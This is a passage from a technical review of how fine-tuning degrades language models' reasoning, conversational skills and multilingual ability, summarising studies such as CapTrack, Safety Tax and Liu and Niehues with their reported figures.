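With the total fixed at 64 attempts, spreading them across checkpoints can beat using the final checkpoint alone only if an earlier checkpoint had a higher success rate on some problem. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL, spreading them out scored higher by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition), 13 on the AMC (an easier one) and 4 on the 2025 AIME. So chance variation with a constant success rate is unlikely to be the full explanation.

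The gains are weaker evidence of how well the model could once solve those problems. If its chance per attempt fell from 3% to 0.5%, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts would fall from 86% to 27%, even though it would fail almost every attempt in both cases. A user would also need a way to recognise the correct answer among the 64. With majority voting, which avoids that problem by picking the most common answer, the gains were about 8, 7 and 7 points. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 13% to 21%, or roughly two more problems out of 30. Temporal sampling recovers some solutions that the final model rarely finds, but the evidence that the model lost reliable skills is weak.

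### Weaker steps after training on short answers

The training in these experiments included worked solutions or rewarded correct ones. Many fine-tuning datasets contain only short answers, and Lobo and colleagues tested how training on them affects a model's chain of thought. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of medical exam questions, one set of common-sense questions and GSM8K. The training examples contained no reasoning steps except in GSM8K, where training on answers alone didn't improve accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model.

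All three models did worse on GSM8K after fine-tuning when prompted to reason step by step, and Llama declined more than GPT-4. The GPT models generally became more accurate when answering directly. Forgotten facts would have hurt those direct answers too, so they probably don't explain the GPT models' losses. Llama's accuracy fell whether its LoRA update had rank 8, 16 or 32.

In one medical example, the original Llama model's reasoning covered the patient's contact lenses, his work in a kindergarten and the appearance of his eye. After fine-tuning, at least seven steps repeated, with slight variations, that the patient had eye pain and needed immediate attention. The model's answer did not follow from its steps even before fine-tuning, since its reasoning supported herpes simplex but its answer was herpes zoster.

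Lobo and colleagues measured that link, which researchers call faithfulness, with three tests:

- They cut the chain after a quarter, half or three-quarters of its steps and asked for the answer. If it matched the answer from the full chain, the missing steps had probably not affected it.
- They replaced the later steps with filler such as "(...)". An unchanged answer again suggested that those steps did little.
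- They paraphrased the later steps. Here a changed answer was the bad sign, because it suggested that the model was responding to the wording and not the argument.

After training on the common-sense questions or one of the medical sets, Llama's chains of thought were generally less faithful on these tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little, but much of GPT-4's reasoning had little influence on its answers even before fine-tuning, so its faithfulness had less room to fall.

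The tests can't always distinguish an unfaithful chain from an unnecessary one. A model that can answer an easy question at once will give the same answer when half its steps are missing. If it repeats one empty sentence eight times, removing the last four repetitions will not change much. Llama's lower faithfulness may therefore partly be another effect of its poorer steps. Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are still at an early stage.

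Fine-tuning can also make a model's chains of thought more faithful but its answers less accurate. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning for faithfulness raised it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy by about 20%.

In *CapTrack*, the reasoning score of the Llama models fell by 8.2% relative to the originals after SFT on a mixture of legal and general examples, mostly because of lower accuracy on SuperGPQA, a broad graduate-level exam. A separate set of measures, covering logical coherence, consistency between steps and the number of steps, fell by 13.6%. *CapTrack* reports only the combined figure for these measures, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from worse reasoning and how much from fewer steps. The models' replies also became much shorter in general.

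Gemma models lost reasoning too, while Qwen models were largely unaffected, and model size made no consistent difference. With DPO, the Llama models lost only 1.2%. Training on general instructions and preferences caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning than training on legal material, so the legal material wasn't the main cause. SuperGPQA requires specialist knowledge, so some of the loss may be of facts rather than reasoning. But *CapTrack* counts school mathematics and programming under knowledge and skills, and those tests account for most of the decline in that category, so that decline probably includes some lost reasoning.

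### Losing the habit of reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought in a marked-off section before the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT can quickly stop these models from producing complete, non-empty chains, even when their accuracy on the task holds up. A likely reason is that many instruction datasets contain no reasoning, so each example trains the model to go straight to the answer. A developer who checks only final answers won't notice the loss until the model meets a problem it can't solve without reasoning step by step.

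*GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic evaluation for AI tutors, reports that switching on thinking mode lowered one of a LoRA-tuned model's scores from 0.72 to 0.22, though it had made almost no difference before fine-tuning. The model could use 1,024 tokens for thinking but left its chain of thought empty, then wrote out mathematical solutions instead of the required labels. Fine-tuning on data with added reasoning brought the score back to 0.72.

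How a model learned to reason affects how easily later training disrupts its reasoning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to competition problems. One version saw a few hundred solutions about eight times each, and the other saw many more solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of new problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the version trained without repetition still solved about 95%, but the version trained with repetition fell to 86.0%. Harsher later training reduced the repetition-trained version's score to 59.3% or below.

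A high score before fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will survive it. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and so did brief practice of the reasoning format with almost no mathematics. The model therefore can't have lost most of its mathematical skill. Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions is a common way to build reasoning models cheaply, and the researchers name two well-known recipes that use it, s1 and LIMO.

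### The alignment tax

Developers also fine-tune models to make them more helpful or less harmful, and any resulting loss of ability is called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured it in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the main experiment, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. They repeated this several times.

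As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its score on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. None of these tests measures step-by-step reasoning directly, although one of the reading tests requires some counting and arithmetic. The study is therefore good evidence that preference training can damage other abilities, but weak evidence that it damages reasoning in particular.

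Lin and colleagues then compared remedies, including early stopping, LoRA, penalties for changing the weights and a penalty for departing from the earlier model's predictions. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Model averaging gave the best balance. It combines the weights before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with the weights afterwards, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

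A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of the old model. Averaging beat rehearsal on two of three benchmarks, even when rehearsal used up to four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pre-training text, too little to represent everything the model had learned.

Lin and colleagues improved the method by choosing a separate $\alpha$ for the lower, middle and upper layers. For Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its win rate against reference replies, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.10% to 9.32%. These gains are small, and they say their method does not eliminate the tax. *CapTrack* found that merging its models with their originals reduced forgetting but also removed some of what the models had learned about law.

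### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence about reasoning. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built with the s1 recipe, for five epochs separately on two datasets, each containing 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In DirectRefusal, the entire chain of thought is "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about why the request is a problem before it declines.

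| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| With SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.80% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the rate of harmful answers. The AIME has 30 problems, so its drop from 40% to 30% is three problems, but on MATH-500 the model trained with DirectRefusal solved over 200 fewer of the 500 problems.

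Huang and colleagues repeated the test on GPQA with two more reasoning models, LIMO and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the distilled model's score by only 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain, while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues present their results as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but SafeChain weakened LIMO's reasoning without making it safer.

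The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve safety and raise reasoning scores on some benchmarks. The DeepSeek result suggests one reason for the disagreement. Another DeepSeek reasoning model wrote SafeChain's examples, so they resemble what the distilled model would write anyway. Huang and colleagues suspect that such familiar data do less damage.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax precisely. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, then

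$$\text{safety tax} = \max\{0,\; J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\}$$

This result shows the size of the loss but not which part of the safety training caused it. DirectRefusal trains a model both to refuse and to reason for only one sentence. Five epochs of training on harmless questions with equally short chains of thought might have damaged its mathematics just as much. Huang and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and they don't report how long the models reasoned about the mathematical problems or whether the models refused any. The short chains are a plausible cause because reasoning also collapsed after ordinary SFT.

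The fragility of drilled models may have added to the damage, since s1.1 and LIMO come from the two recipes that *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* names. But it can't fully explain the damage, because the distilled DeepSeek model also lost 15 points with DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues used only SFT, and they caution that safety training with RL might have different effects. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final RL stage meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning.

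Later work has tried to lower the tax by changing the data or the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own output, a rationale consistent with Huang and colleagues' explanation for the DeepSeek result. It also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning, and a study in which shorter safety chains gave a better balance than longer ones. This is compatible with the damage from DirectRefusal, because even a shortened argument shows the model how to reason, unlike DirectRefusal's fixed sentence. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and uses RL with rewards that a program can check.

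*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the alignment tax and the safety tax as the same thing, and reports that remedies up to that point had reduced it without removing it. The survey also calls the tax inevitable, which goes further than the evidence. The same model lost 30.9 points with one safety dataset and 7.1 with another that had the same number of examples, so much of the loss depends on how developers write the safety data.

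## Dialogue: instruction following, multi-turn consistency and manner of reply

A model can keep its knowledge and reasoning and still become worse at conversation. Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot, asks for a summary in three bullet points without legal jargon, and then asks what happens if the rent is late. The model needs instruction following to produce the three bullet points, and multi-turn consistency to keep jargon out of the second answer. It also has to choose a length and layout for that answer, because the tenant didn't specify them. If the tenant then writes "Is this normal?" without saying what "this" is, the model has to handle an under-specified request. Further training can damage one of these abilities without damaging the others.

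A model can also lose track of a long conversation, for example because an earlier request has dropped out of the context window. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the model's weights haven't changed. A researcher can tell the two apart by running the same conversation through the model before and after training.

### Dialogue models built on news

Researchers noticed the problem in dialogue models much smaller than today's chatbots. He, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, pre-trained a transformer on 100 million sentences of news by having it produce each sentence from the ones before. They then fine-tuned separate copies on everyday English dialogues, telephone calls and film scripts. Pre-training helped, giving a perplexity of 11.5 on the everyday dialogues, compared with 24.8 for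 a model trained on the dialogues alone. But fine-tuning weakened two things the model had learned from the news.

Fine-tuned models lost some of the knowledge they could bring into a conversation. He et al. asked models about 365 topics that had trended on Google in 2016 and scored how much the wording of the replies overlapped with a reference description. Asked about the film Deadpool, the pre-trained model named its star, Ryan Reynolds, while a fine-tuned model replied only that it was a popular movie. The pre-trained model scored 0.347 with prompts in the style of a news report, while the fine-tuned models scored between 0.162 and 0.207 with questions. When the pre-trained model was also given questions, it scored only 0.245, so a user who asks questions loses less than the first comparison suggests.

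The second was attention to what the other speaker had said. He et al. deleted 30% of the words in the preceding conversation and measured the rise in perplexity. A small rise means the model made little use of those words, which tends to produce generic replies. Perplexity rose by 105% in the pre-trained model, but by only 64% after fine-tuning on everyday dialogues and 21% after fine-tuning on telephone calls. The paper gives only one figure for the pre-trained model, so it may come from news text, where earlier sentences could be more informative than in small talk.

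Comparing models trained with and without rehearsal gives better evidence, because both are tested on the same dialogues. He and colleagues mixed news sentences into the fine-tuning data, typically starting with four for every line of dialogue and reducing the share in each epoch. On everyday dialogues, deleting words then raised perplexity by 108%, compared with 64% without rehearsal. People held about 600 eight-turn conversations with each model, and rehearsal raised their average rating from 4.28 to 4.75 for consistency and from 2.82 to 3.40 for knowledge. Perplexity on the dialogue test set improved only from 11.54 to 11.07, so a developer who relied on that measure would have seen little reason to prefer the model trained with rehearsal.

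### Training a finished chatbot on new text

Today's developers often start with a model that already works as a chatbot. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, took Llama-2-7b-chat, which had been through SFT and RL, and gave it continued pre-training on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They tested its manner of reply with 2,000 sentences from TED talks, each in English and in Chinese. They measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences that duplicate another:

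$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{number of sequences}}$$

The first column of results below is for the plain Llama 2 model, without chat training.

| Measure | Plain model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | 79.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 79.6% | 10.3% | 55.2% |
| Repetition, English prompts | 84.3% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
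| Truthfulness score, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Toxicity score, Chinese prompts | 24.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.5% | 46.6% | 49.1% |

The model kept its knowledge and began to answer Chinese prompts in Chinese, presumably the aim of the training. In most other respects it moved back towards the base model. In English, it lost 4.4 of the 5.6 points by which the chat model had beaten the base model on truthfulness.

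Li and Lee consider repetition the most troublesome change. They tried to prevent it by freezing parts of the network or training small additions such as LoRA, but neither approach solved the problem. With a low learning rate, LoRA kept repetition on Chinese prompts to 24.4%, but the model answered only 28.9% of those prompts in Chinese. With a learning rate ten times higher, it answered 90.9% in Chinese, but repetition rose to 62.1%.

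A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that replies in English repeated themselves as little as the original chat model's did, about 10%. The Chinese replies must then account for the rest. If $c$ is the share of replies in Chinese, their own repetition rate is roughly

$$r_{\text{Chinese}} \approx \frac{r_{\text{all}} - 0.103\,(1-c)}{c}$$

This gives 64% for the model trained without protection, 59% for LoRA at the low learning rate and 67% for LoRA at the high one. The six versions with frozen layers or modules all fall between 59% and 67%. So the remedies apparently changed only the number of Chinese replies and did not make them less repetitive.

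The original chat model rarely wrote Chinese, so its low repetition score on Chinese prompts mostly reflects its replies in English. It may never have learned to avoid repetition in Chinese, in which case it could not have forgotten how. The rise in repetition on English prompts, from 8.0% to 13.7%, is a fairer measure of forgetting and is much smaller than the rise on Chinese prompts. The same caution applies to the toxicity scores, since the score on English prompts rose only from 0.03 to 0.05.

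### Knowing the answer but choosing the wrong option

Li and Lee used different tests for knowledge and manner of reply. In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) separated knowledge from instruction following by asking the same question in two forms. In the knowledge form, the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is", and "Tokyo" should be the most probable continuation. The instruction form adds a numbered list of cities and an instruction to choose one, so the correct answer is the number beside Tokyo. A model that passes the first test but fails the second still has the fact but can't use it as instructed.

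Jiang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, writing Python and doing arithmetic. They then retested it on four benchmarks not used in training. Average accuracy rose by 1.93 points on the knowledge form of the benchmarks but fell by 10.24 points on the instruction form. They conclude that the decline comes mainly from weaker instruction following.

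This is instruction following in a narrow sense. The model only had to give the right label a higher probability than the others, so untidy replies can't explain the fall. But three of the six training tasks were multiple-choice, and the model may have learned biases from them, such as favouring a particular label. The result doesn't show whether the model could still write a summary in three bullet points.

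Including solved examples in the prompt lowered accuracy by a further 14.67 points on average. Harmon and colleagues, however, found that examples in the prompt made the programming models less likely to add code to their answers about presidents. Examples can remind a model of the required format, but they help only if the model can still learn from them.

To see what had changed inside the model, Jiang and colleagues looked for a vector that represents the instruction. They ran the model on prompts containing solved examples of a task and recorded the average output of each attention head, one of the small units that make up an attention layer. They then gave the model prompts in which the examples had the wrong answers, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's causal effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer:

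$$\text{effect} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{output replaced}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{output unchanged})$$

The instruction vector is the sum of the recorded averages for the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks. In a demonstration on common-sense questions, adding such a vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that was performing well lowered accuracy from 52% to zero. The vector changed little during fine-tuning, and adding it back restored performance, so Jiang and colleagues think newly learned behaviour had masked the old skill.

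They turned this idea into a training method that adds the vector at full strength at the start of fine-tuning and reduces it to zero as training goes on. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the vector in place. The table gives the average scores after the six tasks.

| Training method | Other benchmarks, no examples | Other benchmarks, with examples | The six new tasks |
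|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.8 | 54.3 | 18.7 |
| LoRA | 48.7 | 26.7 | 47.6 |
| LoRA with the instruction vector | 54.8 | 45.9 | 47.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 52.7 | 54.4 | 34.7 |

Learning without Forgetting, an older method, best preserved the model's ability to use examples but prevented much of the new learning. The instruction vector allowed almost all of the new learning, but the model still scored 8 points below its original result with examples. In this comparison, LoRA without the vector lowered scores on the benchmarks without examples by 4.1 points, less than half the drop on the same four benchmarks in the first experiment. The size of the decline therefore depends on details of the training or scoring.

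Jiang and colleagues tested only one model. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* applies a similar method to several models and also reports better retention.

### Conversation after supervised fine-tuning

*CapTrack* measures conversational abilities more directly, by scoring what models write. It fine-tuned seven chat models from three families with one pass through 60,000 examples, half of them about law. The changes below are relative to each original model and averaged within each family.

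| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Multi-turn consistency | −16.6% | −10.2% | No major fall |
| Attempting under-specified requests | −17.5% | −54.9% | Little change |
| Covering the key points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of reply | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

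The Qwen models changed little on any of these measures, although they lost some ability in other languages. Larger models did not consistently degrade less than smaller ones, but the trouble with under-specified requests and the drop in coverage of key points mainly affected small and medium models.

To measure multi-turn consistency, a judge model scores whether the answer to a follow-up question follows earlier instructions and uses the earlier context. The test needs only a second turn, so a long conversation filling the context window can't explain the drop. The models also did about as well as before on tests with tens of thousands of tokens of input, apart from a minor decline in Gemma. They could still find information in a long text, but they were worse at following earlier instructions. Llama's performance at using software tools fell by 7.2%, mostly in tasks that required several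 turns.

Llama's instruction following also deteriorated unevenly. Its compliance with simple constraints on punctuation, capital letters or the language of the reply was largely unaffected, but its ability to produce output in a required machine-readable format fell by 9.2%.

Most of this decline was reversible. Following SFT with DPO reduced Llama's deficit in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and moved its coverage of key points from 14.1% below the original model's to 4.8% above it. Multi-turn consistency recovered only partly. DPO applied directly to the original models did much less damage than SFT. For example, it shortened replies by at most 6.7%. A plausible reason is that SFT also teaches the length and layout of the example answers, whereas DPO keeps the model near its starting point.

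As with reasoning, the legal material was not the main cause. When the researchers used general training data instead, instruction following got slightly worse and coverage suffered less. They also tried GRPO, the RL method, on three medium-sized models. Average forgetting was about as low as with DPO, but the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format.

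### Losses and preferences

*CapTrack* includes harmful drift in a model's default behaviour in its definition of forgetting. It therefore reports shorter replies and fewer emojis as forgetting, though a law firm might welcome both changes. One can object that this definition turns any unwelcome change into forgetting. Whether a change is harmful depends on the user, so the same fine-tuned model would have forgotten something when a student uses it for long explanations, but nothing when a lawyer uses it for brief ones. The scores don't reflect this difference, since they count every reduction in length as a decline regardless of the user.

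He et al. (2019) used a stricter criterion for when forgetting is a problem. Their fine-tuned models had become much worse at predicting news text, but they did not count that alone as a problem, since they wanted a model for dialogue. They looked instead for lost skills that a dialogue model needs.

*CapTrack* accepts much of the objection. It says that concise and standard replies are an advantage in some fields, and that its framework is for diagnosis, not for ranking models. There is also a good case for measuring these changes, because most people never tell a chatbot how long its answer should be and so get the default.

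Asking a fine-tuned model for its old behaviour can show whether it has lost an ability or only changed its default behaviour. If it still writes 500 words with headings when told to, it has kept the ability. *CapTrack* doesn't run this test for each habit, but its instruction-following score provides indirect evidence because the instructions include length limits and layout requirements. Gemma used 46.5% less formatting by default, but its instruction-following score fell by only 2.9%, which looks like a change in default behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Llama's score fell by 13.5%, which suggests that it also lost some ability.

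Shorter replies are also a loss if they leave out what the reader needs. *CapTrack* breaks a reference answer into claims and has the judge check how many of them the reply includes. Llama's replies became about a third shorter and covered 14.1% less, and Gemma's became 39.3% shorter and covered 18.5% less. Length and coverage were measured on different sets of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the missing text was padding and some was substance.

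The figures for under-specified requests are the hardest to interpret. The test takes about 4,000 tokens of text followed by a question, then removes the question by cutting off the last 100 tokens. According to one part of *CapTrack*'s documentation, a good reply recognises that something is missing and neither invents an answer nor refuses. But the score is the share of replies that attempt the task instead of refusing, so a model would score well if it made up a question and answered it, and badly if it declined to guess. Gemma's fall of 54.9% is a large change in behaviour, but it could be an improvement for a legal tool, where a confident answer to the wrong question may do harm.

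A loss of multi-turn consistency is easier to classify as a failure, because a model that ignores a user's earlier request for plain language is ignoring a stated preference. The size of the loss is less certain, because multi-turn scores tended to fall along with answer length and formatting across *CapTrack*'s models. A short second answer has less room to refer back to the first, and the judge may have marked some answers down for brevity.

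A separate experiment with medical training data gives better evidence of what readers want. A judge model compared replies to requests for medical advice from the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, without being told which was which. After SFT, the fine-tuned version won between 8.9% and 42.2% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and the two Gemma models won fewer than 14%. The judge therefore rated the advice from all seven models as worse after SFT, even though they had just been trained on medical data. After SFT followed by DPO, the fine-tuned versions won between 59.2% and 86.5%.

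That verdict is limited because the judge was a language model, which may favour longer replies more than patients do. The DPO data also contained preferences about the same kind of medical advice, so the models had been trained on material similar to the test. *CapTrack* raises the question of whether DPO restores the earlier behaviour or compensates for it superficially, for example by padding replies. Having people rate replies of equal length from the original and fine-tuned models would help to answer that.

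## Multilingual competence: languages lost when a model specialises

Further training can weaken a model's command of a language in three ways. Suppose a Danish speaker pastes in a letter from the tax office and asks in Danish when the payment is due.

| What the model loses | What the Danish speaker sees | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The wrong date, because the model misread the letter | Multiple-choice questions in Danish, which need only an option as the answer |
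| Generation | The right date, but in broken or repetitive Danish, or no reply at all | Translation from English into Danish |
| Choice of language | The right date, in English | A program that identifies the language of the reply |

Ahuja and Blevins (2026) give an example of each of the first two in *Specializing Without Forgetting*. They continued pre-training Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, on 32 languages, and its accuracy on English reading-comprehension questions fell from 81.3% to 67.4%. They trained another copy only on Austronesian languages, such as Indonesian and Javanese. Its comprehension of those languages hardly changed (66.8% before, 66.1% after), but it returned nothing 57.5% of the time when asked to translate.

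Answering in the wrong language, or switching language partway through a reply, is known as language confusion. It isn't always forgetting, since released models do it too. *OLA* (2026) adds that when users mix two languages in one message, the model has to infer which one they want. (A model may also refuse a harmful request in one language and comply in another.)

### What makes a translation model forget

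Translation is convenient for studying these losses because researchers can train a model on some translation directions and test it on others. Liu and Niehues (2025) did this with five models in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. Two were translation-only M2M-124 models with 175 and 615 million parameters. The other three were chat models: Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion.

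Their small dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs and their large one had 54 million, all with English on one side. They then tested three kinds of translation direction that were missing from the training data.

| Untrained direction | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| New pairing of trained languages | Between any two of Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese | Between any two of Javanese, Malay and Tagalog |
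| New source language | Hebrew, Japanese or Ukrainian into English | Indonesian into English or a trained language |
| New target language | English into Hebrew, Japanese or Ukrainian | English or a trained language into Indonesian |

Liu and Niehues left out translation directions in which both languages were new, such as Japanese to Hebrew, because early tests consistently showed severe losses there. Their results therefore cover the milder cases.

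The amount of training data relative to the model's size mattered most. The models forgot little after training on the small dataset, except for Llama on new pairings. They forgot much more after training on the large one, and some of M2M's scores fell almost to zero. The two datasets also differed in languages and quality, so Liu and Niehues took samples of different sizes from the large one. Most scores barely changed with 12,000 sentences per language pair. Losses appeared at 120,000, mainly in new target languages, and became severe at 1.2 million. Larger versions of the same model forgot less, as Ramasesh and colleagues had found with images.

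The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. In *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) taught a small model the same labelling task in 52 languages, one after another. With a single LoRA adapter shared by all the languages, the average score was about 60 to 61, below the 66.2 from full fine-tuning. Giving each language its own adapter raised the average to between 72 and 73.

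The way a model is told which language to write in also mattered. M2M is given a special token for the target language, while a chat model is given an instruction such as "Translate the given sentence from German to Czech". If the token for Indonesian never appears during fine-tuning, M2M can stop responding to it correctly. M2M's worst losses were in target languages that were absent from fine-tuning, and chat models lost less in those languages.

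To test this explanation, Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the small Qwen model with tokens instead of instructions. They scored translations with COMET, an automatic measure that agrees well with human ratings. For new target languages, the average score was 64.0 before fine-tuning, 65.3 after training with instructions and 60.9 after training with tokens. But from English into Indonesian, where Qwen started out stronger, the score was 71.6 before, 80.9 with instructions and 72.1 with tokens, so training with tokens brought little improvement but caused no forgetting. Qwen had also presumably never used such tokens before, whereas M2M had learned them in its original training.

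### German in, English out

Llama's trouble with new pairings was almost entirely a matter of choosing the wrong language. The results after the small dataset were:

| Measure and model | Trained directions | New pairings | New target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right language: original | 97.9% | 85.1% | 93.5% |
| Right language: trained with English instructions | 96.7% | 22.1% | 94.1% |
| Right language: trained with instructions in the target language | 97.5% | 82.0% | 95.1% |
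| COMET: original | 76.9 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| COMET: trained with English instructions | 81.4 | 57.2 | 79.6 |
| COMET: trained with instructions in the target language | 81.7 | 70.9 | 80.3 |

Every German sentence in the training data was paired with an English one, so the model could learn to respond to German input in English regardless of the instruction. When asked to translate German into Czech, it tended to write English. It had not lost either language, because German to English and English to Czech were among the trained directions, where translation quality rose on average.

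A rough calculation supports this. On new pairings, BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 10.9 to 4.4 after fine-tuning. If translations in the wrong language score zero, dividing BLEU by the share of translations in the right language gives the score for those alone, which was 12.8 before fine-tuning and 19.9 after. The translations in the right language were apparently no worse, although they may have been of sentences that were easier to translate.

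Liu and Niehues prevented most of the loss by training a separate copy of the model with instructions written in the target language. This doesn't show that prompting an already damaged model in another language would restore the ability.

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the right words can remain available. It used prompts that trigger language confusion in Qwen3-8B. At the points where a token from the wrong language became a likely choice, that token was the most probable 56.7% of the time, but a token from the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. The model was tested as released, so the figures describe wrong-language answering in general rather than forgetting.

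Mismatched training data cause the same problem outside translation. *CC-Tuning* (2025) reports that models often reply in the wrong language after fine-tuning with a method whose examples often pair a prompt in one language with an answer in another. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (2022), a study of summarisation, found that mixing in multilingual text made models more likely to write in the right language.

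Fine-tuning a model to reduce language confusion can lower its scores on knowledge tests. *TLPO* (2026) compared methods for reducing this confusion and found that SFT lowered a model's score on a Chinese knowledge test from 55.3% to 41.9%, and on the Arabic version from 47.2% to 36.4%. DPO lowered the scores less, to 53.7% and 43.6%.

### Making translations look alike inside the model

Liu and Niehues also tried cross-lingual alignment, which trains a model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. One method trains a second network to predict a sentence's language from the model's internal representations, and trains the model to make those predictions less accurate. Another makes the representations of translated pairs more similar, and a third also makes those of unrelated sentences less similar.

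On new pairings, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the smaller M2M model's COMET score from 60.5 to 53.0. With each of the three alignment methods, the score instead rose by more than 10 points. The alignment methods improved the larger M2M model's score by only 0.8 to 1.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Both models still lost more than 10 points on new target languages.

The pattern makes sense if new pairings fail because German input cues the model to write English. Alignment weakens this cue by making German sentences harder to distinguish from sentences with the same meaning in other languages. But it can't restore the meaning of a language token once the model has lost it. Liu and Niehues tested only the third method in the chat models, where it again helped mainly on new pairings.

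### Why earlier translation studies disagreed

Older studies of dedicated translation models often reported that fine-tuning almost wiped out the ability to translate in directions left out of the training. Those models were small, and the ones Liu and Niehues tested relied on language tokens, so both conditions for severe forgetting were present.

Studies of larger language models gave mixed results. Richburg and Carpuat (2024) found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on some language pairs could improve translation for others, while Zan and colleagues (2024) found that their fine-tuned Llama 2 models did very poorly in translation directions they had not been trained on. Liu and Niehues saw both outcomes in one Llama 3 model, which improved on new target languages but collapsed on new language pairings. Two studies could therefore disagree because they tested different translation directions or worded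 their instructions differently.

This explanation fits the contrast between older and newer models well, but it is only plausible for the two Llama 2 studies, because Liu and Niehues didn't rerun either of them.

### Adapting a model to new languages

Developers who want a model to handle a new language well usually continue pre-training it on far more text than a translation dataset contains. Ahuja and Blevins used 5 billion tokens for each of five language families. They trained one copy of Gemma on all five families together and a separate copy on each.

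| Test | Before | All families together | One family at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, English | 81.3% | 67.4% | 79.3% |
| Comprehension, all trained languages | 69.9% | 60.2% | 69.6% |
| Comprehension, 22 related languages left out of training | 65.2% | 53.0% | 62.6% |
| Translation to and from English, trained languages (0 to 100) | 33.3 | 53.7 | 44.1 |

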